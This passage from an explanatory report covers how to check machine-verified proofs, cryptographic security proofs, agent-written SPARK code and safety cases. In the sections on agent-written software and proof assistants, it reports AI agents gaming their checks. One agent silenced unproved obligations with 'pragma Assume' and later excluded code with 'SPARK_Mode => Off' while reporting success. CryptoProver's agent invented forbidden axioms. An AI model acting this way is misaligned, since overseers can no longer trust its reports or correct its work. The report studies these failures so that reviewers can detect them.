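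Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) writes that he knows of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Saving every proof so that another program can check it also takes a lot of memory. He prefers the older design that Isabelle uses, in which only a small core of trusted code can create theorems and nobody has to store the proofs. But he notes that people have found bugs in Isabelle too.

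De Moura's post two days later provided some evidence against Paulson's view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further bugs, and nanoda caught every bug he found. The false disproof had needed separate bugs in two programs, which is harder to arrange than a bug in one.

AI models helped find several other faults in proof assistants in 2026. Patrick Hulin had found a different bug in Lean's kernel earlier in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). Searches with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside Lean's kernel, in a function that extracts parts of text strings. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and made Lean display its usual marks of approval beside a nonsensical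 proof a few lines long. The researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

In all these cases, people were looking for bugs or showing that one existed. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. CryptoProver's agent, however, invented axioms even though its instructions forbade it. A reviewer with little time should therefore check the statement and the axioms first.

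### Comparator and independent kernels

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that might be dishonest. The reviewer writes a short "challenge" file that imports only trusted libraries and contains the statement to be proved, with a placeholder instead of a proof. Comparator checks that the submitted project proves exactly this statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts it. Most projects permit only Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics relies on.

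Before the final check, Lean exports the proof as plain data that lists every definition and step. The kernel then reads the data in a separate process, so programs hidden in the project can no longer interfere. This is why the bug that Hulin found could not get a false proof past comparator. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof could still do so because it was in how the kernel checked the proof itself. Lean therefore advises people who may receive malicious proofs to also use an up-to-date version of nanoda.

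Since October 2026, Lean has included a command that rechecks a whole project, and a strict mode that also runs four other kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The four are nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and the last two come with formal proofs about their own code. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean under Breitner's supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

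These proofs still require some trust. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a flawed proof. Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler, which might have bugs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, which has a proof that it follows the same checking method. The two compilers are unlikely to have the same bug, so if both programs accept a proof, a compiler bug is much less likely to be the reason.

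Checking a proof with more kernels does not help if the statement is wrong. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. His version counts 3 + 3 as a valid sum for 20, and all six of comparator's kernel checks accepted its proof.

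Size is another limit. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current method of exporting and rechecking everything does not scale that far. Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that changed.

### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Torres reports that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

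Nobody could have refereed this proof in the usual way, but the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) answers each of Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | They used the definition in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully reviewed |
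| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove the stated theorem? | They put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the project proves exactly that statement |
| Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? | They ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages |

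The first question was unusually easy to answer because the statement takes one line of Lean. The statement is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2 unless it is a negative even number. It also excludes s = 1, where the textbook function has no value. Mathlib's definition is older than the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, published his results and logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* so that others could repeat the checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, since a small change to a definition there could have altered the statement being proved. Two checkers were run on the exported proof: Nanoda took 28 minutes using 80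 threads, and Con-leche took just over three minutes using 64.

Some of Sutherland's checks did not succeed at first, but none of the checkers rejected the proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict on it because they didn't support one of the data types it uses. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof. Lean4lean reached its time limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. When a check does not succeed, a reviewer should find out whether the checker found an error, ran out of time or could not read the file, because only an error is evidence against the proof.

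Alpöge used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string-function fault that Trail of Bits found. Independent checkers are useful in cases like this. Nanoda, for example, is written in Rust and doesn't use that function, so the fault doesn't affect its verdict.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a shorter version, which they had also written with Claude. It has identical theorem statements and is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), who had already checked the original, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that comparator and all six kernels accepted the shorter version after five hours. He ran comparator without its sandbox because his university's computers did not allow the sandbox. Sutherland ran comparator with the sandbox and got the same result.

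These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true, but they don't show why it is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI models. Its second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright.

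## Comparing the proved model with the deployed system

Even a flawless proof covers only the model, and the product people use may differ from it. A proof assistant can't detect any difference, because the product is not part of its input. A reviewer has to look for differences by comparing the model with the standard, the source code and the running software.

### Bluetooth pairing

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key that protects their later messages. In one common mode, both devices show a six-digit number and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for this mode. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published a simple attack that, according to Koblitz and Menezes, worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

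The devices use an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation. A formula adds two points to give a third, and multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it. Slightly simplified, pairing works as follows.

1. Alice picks a secret number a and sends Bob the point A = aP, where P is a fixed public point. Bob picks b and sends B = bP.
2. Alice computes aB and Bob computes bA. Both get the point abP, and its x-coordinate is their key.
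3. They exchange fresh random numbers and hash them together with the x-coordinates of A and B. The six digits come from this hash.

Comparing the digits should reveal an intruder who has replaced A or B. But the digits don't depend on the y-coordinates, so an intruder can set both to 0 and the digits will still match.

The altered points lie on other curves, whose equations differ from the original only in a constant. The addition formula doesn't use that constant, so a device that skips the check calculates with the altered points as usual. On the new curves, adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the "point at infinity", which plays the role of zero. Bob therefore gets zero whenever b is even, and Alice whenever a is even. Both numbers are even with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 25%. In many implementations the shared key is then 0, which the intruder knows. If either number is odd, the two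 devices compute different keys.

Lindell's proof treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates.

| | In the proof | In the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys | Elements of an abstract group | Points with an x- and a y-coordinate |
| Received values | Always elements of the group | Any pair of numbers, unless the device checks them |
| Input to the six-digit number | The whole of A and B | Only the x-coordinates of A and B |

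In the protocol that the proof covered, the altered points would have changed the digits, and the owner would have noticed with probability 0.999999. The devices ran a slightly different protocol, which the proof did not cover.

A reviewer can make the same kind of table for any protocol, with the proof's description in one column and the standard's text in the other. Any value that is hashed, sent or checked in only one column needs an explanation. Here, the devices could stop the attack either by including the y-coordinates in the hash or by rejecting points that are not on the curve.

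### A shared key used in both directions

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web pages, became a standard in 2018 after researchers had published many analyses of its design. Under TLS 1.3, two devices that already share a secret key can use that key to authenticate each other without certificates. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described a reflection attack on this mode that the earlier analyses had missed.

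Suppose Alice and Bob are servers that share a key and store backups for each other, so either may start a connection. When Alice contacts Bob to send him a backup, an adversary intercepts her messages and sends them back to her as if Bob were starting a connection. Alice accepts connections under the shared key, so she answers, and the adversary returns her answers to her original connection as Bob's replies. Both ends use the right key, so every check succeeds. The adversary can't read anything, but Alice records the backup as stored on Bob when she holds the only copies.

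The security proofs assumed that, for each shared key, one party is always the client and the other always the server, but the standard did not require this. The attack that exploits this gap fails if the devices use a separate key for each direction or include their names in the calculation. The second fix is similar to Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol.

This gap is harder to find than the one in Bluetooth because the model and the standard use the same messages. The difference is in how people set up the keys, so it is worth listing who holds each key in the model and in which role, then checking the product's configuration as well as its code.

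### Putting real numbers into a theorem

A theorem can describe the right protocol and still guarantee less than people expect. A well-known dispute about this concerns NMAC, a message authentication code closely related to the widely used HMAC. NMAC processes a message block by block, using a function f to combine each block with a secret value. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved that NMAC is secure if nobody can distinguish f, with a random secret key, from a random function. His proof did not require it to be hard to find collisions, which are different messages with the same hash. This mattered because researchers had recently found collisions in MD5, a popular hash function.

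In simplified form, the main part of the bound on the adversary's advantage is

q² · n · ε

where q is the number of messages, n is their maximum length in blocks, and ε is the best advantage that a short attack on f can achieve. Once this reaches 1, the theorem guarantees nothing. With MD5, f has a 128-bit key. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks (64 megabytes), the result depends heavily on which attacks count.

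| Attacks on f that count | ε | The guarantee ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Trying as many keys as time allows, about 2^20 out of 2^128 | 2^-108 | q = 2^44, about 18 trillion messages |
| Every short attack that exists, including those nobody can find | About 2^-64 | q = 2^22, about 4 million messages |

The first row gives Bellare's estimate, and the second the limit under Koblitz and Menezes's reading. They object that the reduction relies on messages that exist but nobody knows how to find. The proof must therefore assume that f resists every short attack that exists, including those nobody could write down.

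In one very simple attack of this kind, the attacker asks for the output on one fixed block and looks at the first bit. Across all 2^128 keys, that bit is very unlikely to be 1 exactly half the time, and for a typical function the imbalance is around 2^-64. So one of two rules, guessing f when the bit is 1 or guessing f when the bit is 0, is slightly better than a coin toss. Nobody knows which, because finding out would require checking an infeasible number of keys.

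Bellare's figure can be defended because it is stated on the condition that trying keys is the best attack on f. That assumption is sensible for attacks that people can carry out, and an attack that nobody can write down does not threaten a payment network. Koblitz and Menezes accept that such proofs can be correct but consider their practical meaning highly problematic. Neither number corresponds to a real attack. The guarantee runs out at 2^22 messages, but forgeries do not necessarily become possible at that point. In 2014, Peter Gaži, Krzysztof Pietrzak and Michal Rybár published a simpler proof for NMAC whose reduction does not need unknown messages.

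Before relying on a bound like this, a reviewer should recalculate it with the number and length of messages that the product will handle. The number of keys matters too. If a theorem covers a single key and a company ships a million devices, each with its own key, an adversary who needs to break only one of them may have up to a million times the chance of success.

### Software that agents wrote and proved

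AI agents can now write security software and prove things about it in the same session. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), from the German security company secunet, gives the most detailed account. It describes how agents running on GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8 produced a large collection of programs in SPARK, the subset of Ada introduced earlier. These include encryption and signature schemes, and clients for TLS 1.3, SSH (which secures remote logins) and the chat network Matrix. A human supervisor gave high-level directions and reviewed the results but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

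SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, but the total is a poor measure of what the proofs cover. About 10% of the obligations (5,039) belong to a single human-written hash map. The remaining proofs establish very different things in different parts of the collection.

| Part of the collection | What GNATprove established | What it left to tests and review |
|---|---|---|
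| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | The code computes the specified function | Timing |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM | No overflows, out-of-bounds access or uninitialized reads | Whether the output is right |
| SSH, TLS 1.3 and the VPN protocol IKEv2 | The same absence of run-time errors | Whether the code follows the protocol |

None of the protocol programs has been proved secure. The proofs for the SSH client show only that it will not fail in certain ways while it runs, though someone who heard that it was "formally verified" might expect a proof of security.

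Two faults got through the proofs. FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes. One of its steps spreads a secret message over a grid of 64 numbers. The smallest version puts two bits of its 128-bit message in each number. The larger versions have longer messages and need three or four bits per number, but the agent's code always used two. The code never overflowed or read outside its memory, so every proof obligation passed. It also passed the official test vectors (sample inputs with the correct outputs) for the smallest version. Only the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

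The second fault was in SSH. After two machines have agreed on a secret K, they derive each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order:

- The standard requires K, H, X, session identifier.
- The agent's code used K, X, H, session identifier.

H is a hash of the opening messages, and X is a letter that indicates which key to derive. The opening phase of the connection uses H but none of the derived keys, so it appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, the most common SSH program. Two copies of the agent's own software would have made the same swap and communicated without error. To find a fault like this, a tester needs a program that somebody else wrote from the same standard.

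In both cases, nobody had written the relevant requirement as something to prove. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that a swapped field would cause a proof to fail. Until they do, a reviewer should check that the test vectors cover every version and option the product offers, and should ask who wrote the tests. Philipp warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in each, and says secunet did not separately audit the generated tests.

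### Obligations that the agent silenced

The agent also reported success without having proved all of the code. During the first attempt at ML-KEM, it could not prove some obligations, so it used "pragma Assume", which makes GNATprove accept a fact without proof. Human review caught this, and the supervisor added a rule against it to the agent's instructions. The agent stopped using the command in this way, but it then began marking many parts of the code with "SPARK_Mode => Off", which excludes them from the proof.

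CryptoProver's agent also invented axioms despite a written rule against it, so its developers had a program enforce each rule. That is harder here because some uses of the second command are legitimate. For example, code that communicates over the network or collects random numbers from the operating system has to stay outside SPARK. Philipp therefore relies on the instructions and human review. A program could still list every use of both commands, and a person could check that each has a good reason. The list would also show which parts of the product have no proof.

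Philipp estimates that this way of working took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand, but calls the estimate illustrative only. It comes from one comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks for a FrodoKEM implementation that took roughly six hours of supervision. The saving doesn't cover comparing the specification with the standard, which the supervisor still has to do.

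### Timing

GNATprove's proofs don't cover running time, which can reveal secrets even when the code is correct, as in the tag comparison described earlier. So secunet added two automatic checks that the agent's code had to pass. TIMECOP reports any point where the program's path or its memory accesses depend on secret data. Dudect runs the code many times on two kinds of input and tests statistically whether the running times differ.

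Philipp calls the results "validated" instead of "proven" because both tools examine only the runs somebody chose to make. They would miss a leak on an untested processor or input. Philipp's summary also lists timing checks for AES, X25519, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, but none for ML-DSA or the other new signature schemes. A reviewer who reads that a collection "passed timing checks" should find out which parts passed.

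Compilers sometimes turn source code written to run in constant time into compiled code that branches on a secret, so the test has to run on the program that will ship, built with its release settings.

Error messages can leak secrets in a similar way. The repaired security proof for RSA with OAEP covered an adversary who can have other ciphertexts decrypted, but in its model the adversary learns from a rejection only that the ciphertext was invalid. In 2001 James Manger recovered messages by using either the wording of the errors that implementations returned for bad ciphertexts or the delay before those errors. Koblitz and Menezes add that defences can conflict. Programmers may insert dummy steps so that a 0 and a 1 in the key take equally long to process, but an attacker who can cause faults in the device may then recognize a dummy step because disturbing it doesn't change the output.

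### The libcrux dispute

Human experts can also give users a mistaken idea of what a proof covers. Critics accused Cryspen, which develops the Rust cryptographic library libcrux, of doing this in 2026. Parts of libcrux have machine-checked proofs.

In November 2025, a user found that the library's ML-DSA code produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. The fault was in unverified code for processors that lack special instructions for SHA-3. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* criticized Cryspen for advertising "the highest level of assurance" and for not announcing the fault publicly. It listed further defects in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a 32-bit message counter would return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse nonces, which can expose the encrypted messages. In another, verified decryption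 code correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of handling the error.

Some of the defects affected fewer users than the criticism might suggest. For example, hpke-rs, an encryption library that can use several cryptographic back ends, lacked a check for an all-zero shared secret. Applications that used libcrux as the back end were not affected, according to RustSec's security advisory *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret*.

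Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verified libraries still have bugs, mostly in the unverified code around the verified core, and that users also need testing and review. His example was HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the small unverified part. He described libcrux as a young, pre-release library whose documentation states what has been proved, and wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code.

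Symbolic Software then looked for one. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, reports two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. The simplest is a rounding error. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands x by computing

(3329 · x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

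The formal specification added 1664 instead of 2^(d−1). With d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 1/2, which rounds down to 0, but the formal specification gives 1664/2 = 832. The author seems to have copied the constant from compression, where it is correct.

The library's Rust code had the right formula, so users got correct results. But no one could have completed a proof that the code matches this specification, because the two disagree. The error survived because the build settings made the verifier admit the relevant modules without checking them. The false lemma, that certain 12-bit values fit into one bit, survived for a similar reason. The project's status file nevertheless listed these modules as fully verified.

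Whether Bhargavan's statement was wrong depends on what "verified code" includes. None of the three errors was in the Rust code that people run, which supports his view that the verified implementations had held up. But the errors show that the documentation listed proofs that the verifier had not checked, and a user would have relied on that documentation to decide how much testing to do.

Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later collected thirteen vulnerabilities from the two libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) attributes nine to unverified code and four to specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically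 after each change.

A reviewer can apply the same checks without taking a side in the dispute. The reviewer can see in the build log which modules the verifier checked and which it admitted without checking, which is better evidence than a status page. Running the specification on the standard's test vectors, or even just on zero, would have exposed the rounding error in minutes. The reviewer can also trace a call from the product down to the verified core and note each piece of unverified code on the way.

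### When the assumption turns out to be weaker

Even if the product matches the model exactly, the proof depends on its assumptions, and these can weaken after people have started to rely on them. HAWK was a signature scheme in NIST's search for additional methods that resist quantum computers. It disguises a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to recognize that the original and disguised lattices have the same shape.

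HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Claude found a kind of symmetry in the lattice that earlier researchers had proved would help an attacker, though they had not determined whether anyone could find one. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of steps needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The published attack program takes less than four hours on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026).

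The attack remains impractical for larger keys. HAWK could regain its intended strength by doubling its key size, but it would then no longer be efficient enough to compete, and its designers withdrew it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes one designer, Léo Ducas, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of those attacks with a colleague, believes only a modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

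Two years without a successful attack were therefore weaker evidence of security than they seemed. A reviewer judging an assumption should ask how close the failed attacks came and how much margin the chosen key size leaves, as well as how long the problem has been public. Ducas says the team deliberately pushed the design towards maximum efficiency, and such a design has less margin against an improved attack.

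Reports of attacks need the same careful reading as reports of proofs. In the same project, Claude sped up an attack on AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't affect AES as people use it, because it applies to a weakened version with seven of the usual ten rounds and assumes that the adversary can obtain the encryption of 2^105 chosen messages. It was also harder to confirm than the HAWK attack, which researchers can test by checking whether it recovers a random key. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES attack.

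### The lattice theorems and the deployed standards

The machine-checked proofs of Anthropic's lattice results, described earlier, did not settle whether ML-KEM and ML-DSA were still safe. These are the NIST standards for key exchange and signatures, and they are based on such lattices.

The main theorem states that, for a fixed number of components k, a quantum attack runs in time n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each component. The "O" leaves a constant in the exponent unspecified, and whether the attack is practical depends on that constant. Both standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8. If the constant were 1, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the standards.

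The group also points out that the attack's advantage appears as n increases, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256. Ryan (2026) adds in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the size of the random errors and other parameters strongly affect whether an attack works. Anthropic's paper says the attack is not practical against either standard.

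These assessments could change, because the attack exploits the same kind of algebraic structure that the standards use, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group expects improvements to the attack soon. It is not yet known whether those improvements will make the standards easier to break. However, Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers or for lattices without the special structure, and some of its other theorems strengthen the case for those lattices.

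On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster, starting with high-risk systems. Two days earlier, Ryan had advised organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because hurrying to replace keys or algorithms could introduce mistakes. The two recommendations are compatible because NIST was mainly addressing organizations that still rely on older methods, which a quantum computer could break with far less work.

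NIST also mentioned a warning from the US National Security Agency, which readers could easily confuse with the lattice results. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Officials said these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Anyone can check the lattice results by reading the theorem, looking up the parameters of the standards and repeating the estimate of the computing resources required, but the officials did not base their warning on a published theorem that outsiders could check.

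## Checking safety arguments that rest on evidence

Unlike the officials' warning, a safety case lets a reviewer trace each claim to a test report or a training record and judge whether that evidence is good enough. A formal verifier cannot make that judgment, so a polished document that misses a hazard can pass every formal check.

### From the claim to the evidence

Besides claims, sub-claims and evidence, most safety cases contain a context, which defines the terms and limits of the top claim, and strategies, which explain how the author breaks a claim into sub-claims. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, works through an example. One thread, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

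- Top claim: the aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment.
- Context: the exact aircraft and its equipment, the operation, the environment, and what "acceptably safe" means.
- Strategy: argue separately that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely.
- Sub-claim for the second part: the crew are competent.
- Lower sub-claims: crew members are qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice, and pass regular checks.
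- Evidence: training records, logbooks and reports from check flights.

The manual warns that a claim about all operations in all environments would be unconvincing. A clear context also shows when a safety case stops applying. If the air force sends the aircraft on a new kind of mission, someone has to check whether the old evidence still supports the claim.

Writing out the sub-claims can reveal that one is false. For example, "All aircrew are qualified" is false for any unit that trains aircrew, because trainees fly too. The manual suggests claiming instead that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor, which is realistic and can be documented.

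The example also contains a much larger assumption, that somebody has identified all the credible hazards. The sub-claim that the written orders deal with the hazards depends on this assumption, but proof that the orders exist and that crews follow them does not support it.

Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The GSN standard recommends an order for reviewing them, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, summarize:

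1. Find each claim and the evidence offered for it.
2. Look for structural faults, such as circular arguments, unsupported claims, and evidence with no clear role.
3. Check that the wording and context are complete and unambiguous.
4. Try to defeat the argument, and decide whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion.

Each step needs more knowledge of the system than the one before. Reviewers may never reach the last step, because the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues note that people who have to find the argument in that much material tend to comment mainly on its presentation.

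### The search for defeaters

GSN distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think its support is inadequate. In the earlier payroll example, a log showing that the agent paid forty people twice would rebut the claim that it rarely makes harmful changes. Learning that the restoration drill used a tiny test database would undercut the claim that staff can restore the data in time. Staff might still be able to, but the drill would no longer be a good reason to think so.

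A reviewer can search for defeaters by asking a different question about each part of the case:

- For a claim, what would we see if it were false, and has anyone looked?
- For an inference, could all the sub-claims be true and the claim above them still be false?
- For a piece of evidence, could an unsafe system have produced the same result?

The second question exposes a gap in the payroll case. Suppose the agent rarely makes a harmful change, and staff can always restore the previous day's data. A harmful change could still go unnoticed for a month, and by then the previous day's data would contain it too. The case also needs the sub-claim that staff will notice harmful changes within a day.

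The author can respond to a defeater by changing the system, gathering more evidence, narrowing the claim or recording the doubt as a remaining risk. The order in which defeaters are resolved matters because reviewers can miss one that would defeat the whole argument in a long list of minor doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to AI systems, discusses how to decide which defeaters to resolve first.

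### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a compartment where fuel could reach the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air. The fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, so it is quite possible that no part had failed before the fire.

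The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed by 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. His conclusion appears in the executive summary, which *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints. *MASSC Issue 3* lists specific errors in the safety case.

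| In the safety case | In the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
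| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | There were 30 leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

An aircraft would need 114 years to fly a million hours, even if it never landed. A mechanic could have corrected that figure from memory, and anyone who looked into the compartment would have seen that it had no fire suppression system. But the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in preparing the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that very few people at the Nimrod's home base even knew the safety case existed.

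The document was also visibly unfinished. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct, was among those left unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

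Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a way to document that conclusion. But much of the 30-year record came from different conditions. The refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, and the air force had used the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s.

A reviewer can guard against this by picking several safeguards from the document and asking to see each one working. Starting with the hazards that remain open also helps. The document's length doesn't indicate its quality. Haddon-Cave complained that consultants padded safety cases to give them a "thud factor", and a language model can now produce equally long ones in minutes.

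### Safety cases drafted by models

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to show that their connected products are secure. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) used an agent running on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, to write security arguments for PATROLIoT, a wildfire detection system made up of sensors and cameras. The agent searched the company's documents and produced 70 assurance cases. "Assurance case" is the general term for safety cases and similar arguments about security or reliability.

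Of the 356 pieces of evidence in the cases, 307 referred to a source and 49, or about 14%, did not. Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the missing references as useful signs of gaps in the company's documentation. But the model could also have invented the evidence, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations. A reference also doesn't show that the source supports the claim, and Ikhwantri and colleagues say that their figure measures traceability, not correctness.

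They also trained a second program to judge whether a piece of text supports the claim above it, and report 88% accuracy on records from an independent audit. The test had at most 30 examples, so one mistake changes the result by three or four percentage points. The product's owner also rated the plausibility of the program's explanations for 60 judgments, giving an average of 3.06 out of 5. A reviewer of such a document should first ask about every item that has no source, then open the sources for the claims that matter most.

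Models also write objections that are too general to act on. In 2024, Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A defeater had to state what was wrong, where, and why it mattered, and two human reviewers rated each part as missing, generic, or specific and reasonable. In one defeater, GPT-4 wrote that the collider relied entirely on one system to detect a dangerous loss of the particle beam. The defeater identified the system and the claim precisely, but the only reason it gave was that the system might fail. Each reviewer rated between a quarter and a third of the reasons as generic.

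Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, mention a related criticism of this research, that many of the "defeaters" models produce are hazards or component failures rather than faults in the reasoning. A list of hazards is useful, but it does not test whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. They also cite studies in which GPT-4 drafted whole safety cases with moderate success but lacked knowledge of the field. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model will have more general knowledge of aircraft, but it still can't account for gaps in a particular aircraft's insulation unless somebody tells it about them.

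Hazard analysis comes before the safety case, and its errors are harder to see because nothing in the document shows that a hazard is missing. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an established method for finding potential accidents in which every component works but the interactions between them are unsafe, as probably happened on the Nimrod. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, finds the control actions that could create those hazards, and writes constraints to prevent them.

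*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform hazard analysis. It finds hazards in the software around the model that would remain even with a perfect model:

- The tool does not log one of its calls to the model.
- Two parts of the analysis come from different versions of the model, and nobody is told.
- The model's governing instructions change between runs.
- Someone tampers with the system description and so steers the analysis.
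- The tool emails a report while validation errors remain unresolved.

These are possible failures found by analysis, which did not measure how often they occur. Based on them, a reviewer can ask for the log, the model versions, the instructions and the list of unresolved errors. Without these records, nobody can repeat the analysis or find out why a hazard is missing.

### Models as reviewers of safety cases

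Yu and colleagues had four models review four assurance cases written by people. The cases covered a lane-keeping system, an infusion pump that gives patients pain relief, part of a self-driving car, and a messaging server. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now long out of date. Each model applied the four GSN steps separately to each case, with three kinds of prompt and five runs per prompt, for 960 reviews in total.

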